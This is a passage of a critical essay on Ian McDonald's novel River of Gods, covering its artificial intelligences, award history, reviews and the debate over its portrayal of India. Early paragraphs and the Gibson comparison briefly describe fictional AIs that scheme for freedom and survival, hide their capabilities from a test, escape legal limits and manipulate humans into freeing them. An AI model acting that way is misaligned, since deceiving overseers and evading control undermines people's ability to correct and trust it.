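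Grant suggests that the aeais can stand for any group that suffers discrimination. This comparison works best for the lesser aeais. In "The Djinn's Wife", one of the later stories that Vector discusses, a dancer in Delhi marries A. J. Rao, an aeai who is a diplomat and also acts in *Town and Country*. An elderly relative applies an old prejudice to him, telling her that it is like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian, and that Rao is "not a real person". The comparison works less well for Generation Three aeais because, unlike any persecuted minority in history, they are thousands of times more capable than the people persecuting them.

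Monsen objects instead that the characters keep saying aeais will not think like humans, but in the end the aeais behave just as humans would, or as the gods that humans have imagined. They want freedom and survival, and they scheme to get them. The criticism is fair, though McDonald has a partial defence, because at least one of these aeais grew up inside a soap opera and probably learned something from its plots.

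The ban is also flawed because the Hamilton Acts sort aeais by how human they seem, when the danger comes from how much they can do. Generation Three aeais can hide their abilities from such a test, and they have somewhere to escape to. Rao can't conceal how human he seems, because his job and his marriage depend on it, so he becomes a criminal on the day Awadh signs the Acts.

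## Awards, reviews and the argument over its India

*River of Gods* won the British Science Fiction Association Award for best novel, which the association's members vote on. It won in early 2005 as a 2004 book, so some sources date the award to 2004 and others to 2005. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *British SF Association Awards 2005* lists the five books it beat: Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell*, Kim Stanley Robinson's *Forty Signs of Rain*, Alastair Reynolds's *Century Rain*, Ken MacLeod's *Newton's Wake* and Jon Courtenay Grimwood's *Stamping Butterflies*.

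### The Hugo and the other prizes of 2005

*River of Gods* also competed with Clarke's novel for the Hugo, which members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention award. The other finalists were Iain M. Banks's *The Algebraist*, Charles Stross's *Iron Sunrise* and China Miéville's *Iron Council*, according to Locus's *Hugo and Campbell Awards Nominations* (2005). The nomination was McDonald's first for a Hugo. All five authors came from the United Kingdom, apparently for the first time, according to *The 2005 Hugo Nominees (fiction)* (2005), a voter's assessment of the whole ballot. Niall Harrison, a former editor of Strange Horizons, was at the announcement and later recalled that only three British writers had ever won the category.

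Some fans put the all-British list down to home advantage, since the convention was in Glasgow that year. Aitch Eye (2005), in *2005 Hugo winners*, quotes a reply by Cheryl Morgan, who edited the fan magazine *Emerald City*. The more than 5,500 members of the previous convention, in Boston, could also nominate, and Morgan guessed that about a hundred of them were British. The Glasgow convention had only about 500 British members when nominations closed. Morgan concluded that American fans had only themselves to blame for the all-British list.

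Morgan's figures show that Americans could have produced a different list, but not that they influenced this one much. According to the press notice that Stewart (2005) posted, only 424 people nominated a novel, so five or six hundred British fans could have had a lot of influence if they were keener to nominate. *River of Gods* and *The Algebraist* had come out only in Britain, which also suggests that British readers did much of the nominating. Langford (2005) reported in *Ansible 218* that Terry Pratchett turned down a nomination that would have pushed Banks off the ballot, but Pratchett was also British.

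*River of Gods* still had no American edition when Hugo voting closed on 8 July 2005. The prize, announced on 7 August, went to Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell* (The Hugo Awards, *2005 Hugo Awards*). McDonald's novel probably came second. In *Life After WorldCon* (2005), Lou Anders, who was about to publish it at Pyr, recalls learning at a party for the losing nominees that it had trailed by only a few votes. Anders had an interest in promoting the book, but the convention put detailed voting figures online, so anyone could check his claim. He had not expected the vote to be close. Clarke's book was a bestseller and *Time* magazine's novel of the year, and publishers in thirty countries had bought it before it appeared in the United States.

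*River of Gods* was shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, which a panel of judges gives to a science fiction novel published in Britain, but lost to *Iron Council*. It missed the final five for best science fiction novel in the Locus Awards, which *Locus* readers vote on. The lack of an American edition may have hurt it there, although *The Algebraist* reached the final five without one.

### Praise and complaints

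Enthusiasm spread quickly online. Boing Boing published *Ian McDonald's brilliant new novel, River of Gods* (2004) on 12 June, the month the novel came out, and called it "Bollywoodpunk" in the headline. Sauvé had given up on an earlier very long novel by McDonald and did not want to read another, but he noticed that science fiction bloggers were raving about this one, and it won him over too.

Most of the newspaper praise now circulates in extracts that Pyr chose to sell the American edition, and publishers tend to leave out criticism. Pyr quotes *Publishers Weekly* on the novel's many gods and cultures and on its promise that readers "will become increasingly hooked", but omits the preceding warning that the "deliberate pace and lack of explanation require patience at the outset". The extracts therefore show what reviewers admired more reliably than how much they admired it.

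The novelist Christopher Priest, in the *Guardian*, called the book "a staggering achievement" and found it endlessly surprising. The *Washington Post* admired its social range, from rioting mobs to lavish parties, and its portrayal of technology subtly changing people's lives. James Sallis, in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, grouped it with a few novels that seem to do everything at once, such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station*.

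In Strange Horizons, Mark Teppo calls *River of Gods* a Bollywood novel, partly because it is set in India but also because McDonald, like Indian film-makers, lets gods and ordinary life share the same scene without apologising for it. Teppo also considers it a true novel of the twenty-first century because McDonald takes seriously the growing influence of non-American cultures. He regretted leaving each character at the end of a chapter until he turned the page and found another story he had been waiting for.

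Readers had more trouble with the beginning. The reviewer in *EPS Review #115* found the start slow and slightly confusing because it introduced so many characters, though he preferred too much going on to too little. Shenoy thought the novel became easier after about a hundred pages. He also wanted the last hundred to move faster, which is a more serious complaint because McDonald has introduced everyone by then. Ryun Patterson of the website Bookgasm disagreed about the ending and praised McDonald for knowing how to finish a long book.

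Even admirers mentioned how dense the novel is. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found it sometimes difficult but still ranked it among the year's best science fiction. The *San Antonio Express-News*, in a review quoted on Pyr's blog, suspected that a second reading would reveal much more. On the academic blog Crooked Timber, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2005, *Hugo nominees*) warmly recommended the novel to people who already love science fiction, but not to anyone else. He worried that other readers would suffer too much "future-shock". British shops, however, had sold it to those readers as mainstream fiction.

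The *Express-News* thought the glossary made the book easier to read, but the frustrated reviewer at Stupc did not. A glossary matters more here than in most novels about India because McDonald mixes real Hindi with invented slang. A reader who meets "nute", "soapi" and "sadhu" may not know that only "sadhu" is a real word. Science fiction readers are used to working out strange terms from context, which may be why many of them minded the unfamiliar vocabulary less.

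Others complained that the story of the artificial intelligences was familiar. Yee found the plot slow and predictable. Farrell, who enjoyed it, noticed how much it draws on Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and *Count Zero* (1986). In *Neuromancer*, an artificial intelligence manipulates a group of humans into freeing it from legal limits that special police enforce. In *Count Zero*, artificial minds present themselves as voodoo gods. McDonald's Generation Three aeais, with their human pawns, Krishna Cops and Hindu gods, clearly derive from Gibson's artificial intelligences.

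In one of Pyr's extracts, *The New York Review of Science Fiction*'s reviewer accepted that the ideas had appeared elsewhere, but argued that McDonald develops them further and in a new setting. The soap opera is the best evidence for this. McDonald's machines want to be free, as Gibson's do, but they have also spent years entertaining a country that does not know what they are.

### A Western writer's India

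Strange Horizons observed a few years later that almost every review of the novel discussed its Indian setting at length because it was so unusual. Many early reviewers said they knew little about India. One, in *McDonald, Ian -- River of Gods*, did not know whether the book gives an accurate sense of the country but wrote that "it's good enough to make me believe". Farrell was unsure whether the portrayal was authentic, or even meant to be, and asked to hear from Indian readers.

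Pradeep Sebastian reviewed the novel for *The Hindu*, a leading Indian newspaper. He had passed it over several times, assuming it was "one more lightweight take on India by a foreigner", according to *India's National Newspaper on the River*, a post on the blog of Pyr, the novel's American publisher. Sebastian ranked it above every other foreigner's thriller about India, including Gregory David Roberts's *Shantaram* and Leslie Forbes's *Bombay Ice*, but this compares McDonald only with other thriller writers. Pyr's own copy calls the book "the great Indian novel of the new millennium", which would invite comparison with Salman Rushdie and Arundhati Roy.

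The *Times of India* said the novel was "not bad for a firang", meaning a foreigner. Shenoy, "speaking as an Indian", thought McDonald had done his research into the country's culture, philosophies and "dark underbelly", and found the future vivid. The review on Irenees is just as favourable, but it shares whole phrases with Sebastian's, so it should not count as an independent opinion.

Scholars have discussed the same question in terms of Orientalism, a word the critic Edward Said gave its modern meaning in his 1978 book of that name. Said argued that European writers and scholars had portrayed the East as exotic, irrational and unchanging, the opposite of a rational and progressive West, and that this portrayal helped to justify colonial rule. An Orientalist writer in this sense can admire the East and still treat its people as background.

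In *Crossing the Border* (2016), Suparno Banerjee argues that McDonald's Indian fiction departs from the Orientalism common in mainstream Western science fiction. He does not consider the books flawless, but he thinks McDonald's empathy with the people he writes about suits an age of globalisation, in which more and more fiction crosses cultural borders. He draws on the work of Shameem Black and Peter Heehs on how writers represent other cultures.

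Banerjee also argues that a writer needs a deep understanding of the culture, but warns that relying too heavily on "native informants" can create false expectations. In anthropology, the term means local people who explain a culture to visiting researchers. One person's account may come to stand for a whole society. The same caution applies to judging the novel. Sebastian and Shenoy can say whether McDonald's India convinces them, but neither can speak for a Muslim civil servant in Varanasi or a village girl who has married into the city.

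The novel's structure gives Banerjee's case some support. Farrell pointed out that only two of the viewpoint characters are Westerners, and argued that they are there for contrast rather than to explain India to the reader. Najia, a Swedish-Afghan, could count as a third. Farrell also noted that McDonald's West is still rich and powerful but is losing ground because it tries to shut out new technology. That reverses the usual Orientalist picture, since India now drives historical change. But Farrell understates what the two Americans do. McDonald sends Lull and Durnau to make sense of the Tabernacle, so the task of explaining the biggest mystery in a book about India goes largely to visitors.

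Winter (2012), in *Epistemic Polyverses and the Subaltern*, examines the novel and *Evolution's Shore* (the American title of the first Chaga book) as fiction about a "postcolonial world-system". World-systems theorists treat the world as one economy, in which a rich core profits from the labour and resources of a poorer periphery. A subaltern is someone with so little power that those in charge rarely hear or record what they say. Both ideas fit *River of Gods* well. Through the Hamilton Acts, the core sets rules for the periphery, and Shiv comes closer than any other main character to being a subaltern.

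Other readers found the portrait less convincing. Yee thought the scenes of Indian life were mostly decoration and that McDonald fell back on clichés. A reviewer for the blog Weighing A Pig, in an extract on Worlds Without End, granted that McDonald had been respectful and had done "heaps of research", but felt that the book taught him little about India. "My preconceptions were reinforced," he wrote. Since McDonald went on to set novels in Brazil and Turkey, this reviewer suspected that he used setting as a technique he could repeat from country to country. McDonald's remark about seeing a gap in the market lends this suspicion some support. But a writer can choose a place for commercial reasons and still write about it well, and at least the dispute over the Ganges would be hard to set in Turkey.

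The complaint about clichés is stronger. Burning pyres, holy men, religious mobs and a man run through with a trident are images of India that many Western readers already have. McDonald balances them with energy executives, call-centre workers and a civil servant ruined by a news story, but they remain among the book's most memorable images. Some of the praise also made India sound exotic. Teppo thought India suited a story about God and machines partly because of its "ready acceptance of supernatural beings", and the Stupc reviewer opened by calling India already "a pretty alien location" for many Western readers.

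couchtomoon proposed a sensible limit. However respectful an outsider's novel is, it "cannot be the book to define India", and readers should take this one as a guide to how McDonald imagines technology and society changing. Not everyone saw a problem at all. One reader on Goodreads made fun of the idea that a white author should not write about India.

### *Cyberabad Days* and later reputation

McDonald returned to the same future in *Cyberabad Days* (2009), a collection of seven stories. In "Sanjeev and Robotwallah", a boy longs to join the teenagers who control robot war machines. "Kyle Meets the River" is about an American boy in Bharat whose best friend, Salim, faces racism at their school. "The Little Goddess" follows a girl whom Nepal worships as a living goddess until she first bleeds. She becomes an aeai smuggler and ends up with five powerful aeais in her head, which give her something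 like a goddess's powers.

*Techno Tradition*, a review in the Indian magazine *Open*, praised the collection and called *River of Gods* "a stunner". The reviewer enjoyed the vocabulary that sent other readers to the glossary, and liked that McDonald makes no concessions to Western readers, who have to find out for themselves that a *jharokha* is an overhanging balcony and a *garbhgriha* the inner sanctum of a temple.

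The stories did better at the Hugos than the novel had. "The Little Goddess" was a finalist for best novella in 2006 (The Hugo Awards). "The Djinn's Wife", about the dancer who marries an aeai, won best novelette in 2007 (World Science Fiction Society, *The Hugo Awards 2007*, 2007). "Vishnu at the Cat Circus" was a finalist for best novella in 2010 (Aussiecon 4, *2010 Hugo Awards*, 2010).

In 2016 Shenoy wrote that McDonald's reputation for stories about rapid change in non-Western societies rested largely on *River of Gods*, and that *Brasyl* and *The Dervish House*, his novels about Brazil and Turkey, had confirmed it. The publisher of a later British reissue went much further, claiming in its blurb on Lovereading that the novel "blew apart" the genre's narrow concern with Britain and America and gave it a new global consciousness.

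The Indian critic Nilanjana Roy was more cautious in a 2009 column for Business Standard. She hoped that McDonald's success might open "firmly shut doors a crack wider" for science fiction set in the developing world, but thought it would take several writers like him before foreign publishers accepted such work. Writers in India still found that market hard to enter, and the novelist Anil Menon advised them to write for readers at home. The blurb also gives McDonald too much credit for being first. In the year *River of Gods* won the British Science Fiction Association's novel award, the Indian writer Vandana Singh was shortlisted for the short fiction award, which went to Stephen Baxter, with "Delhi", a story from an anthology of postcolonial science fiction.
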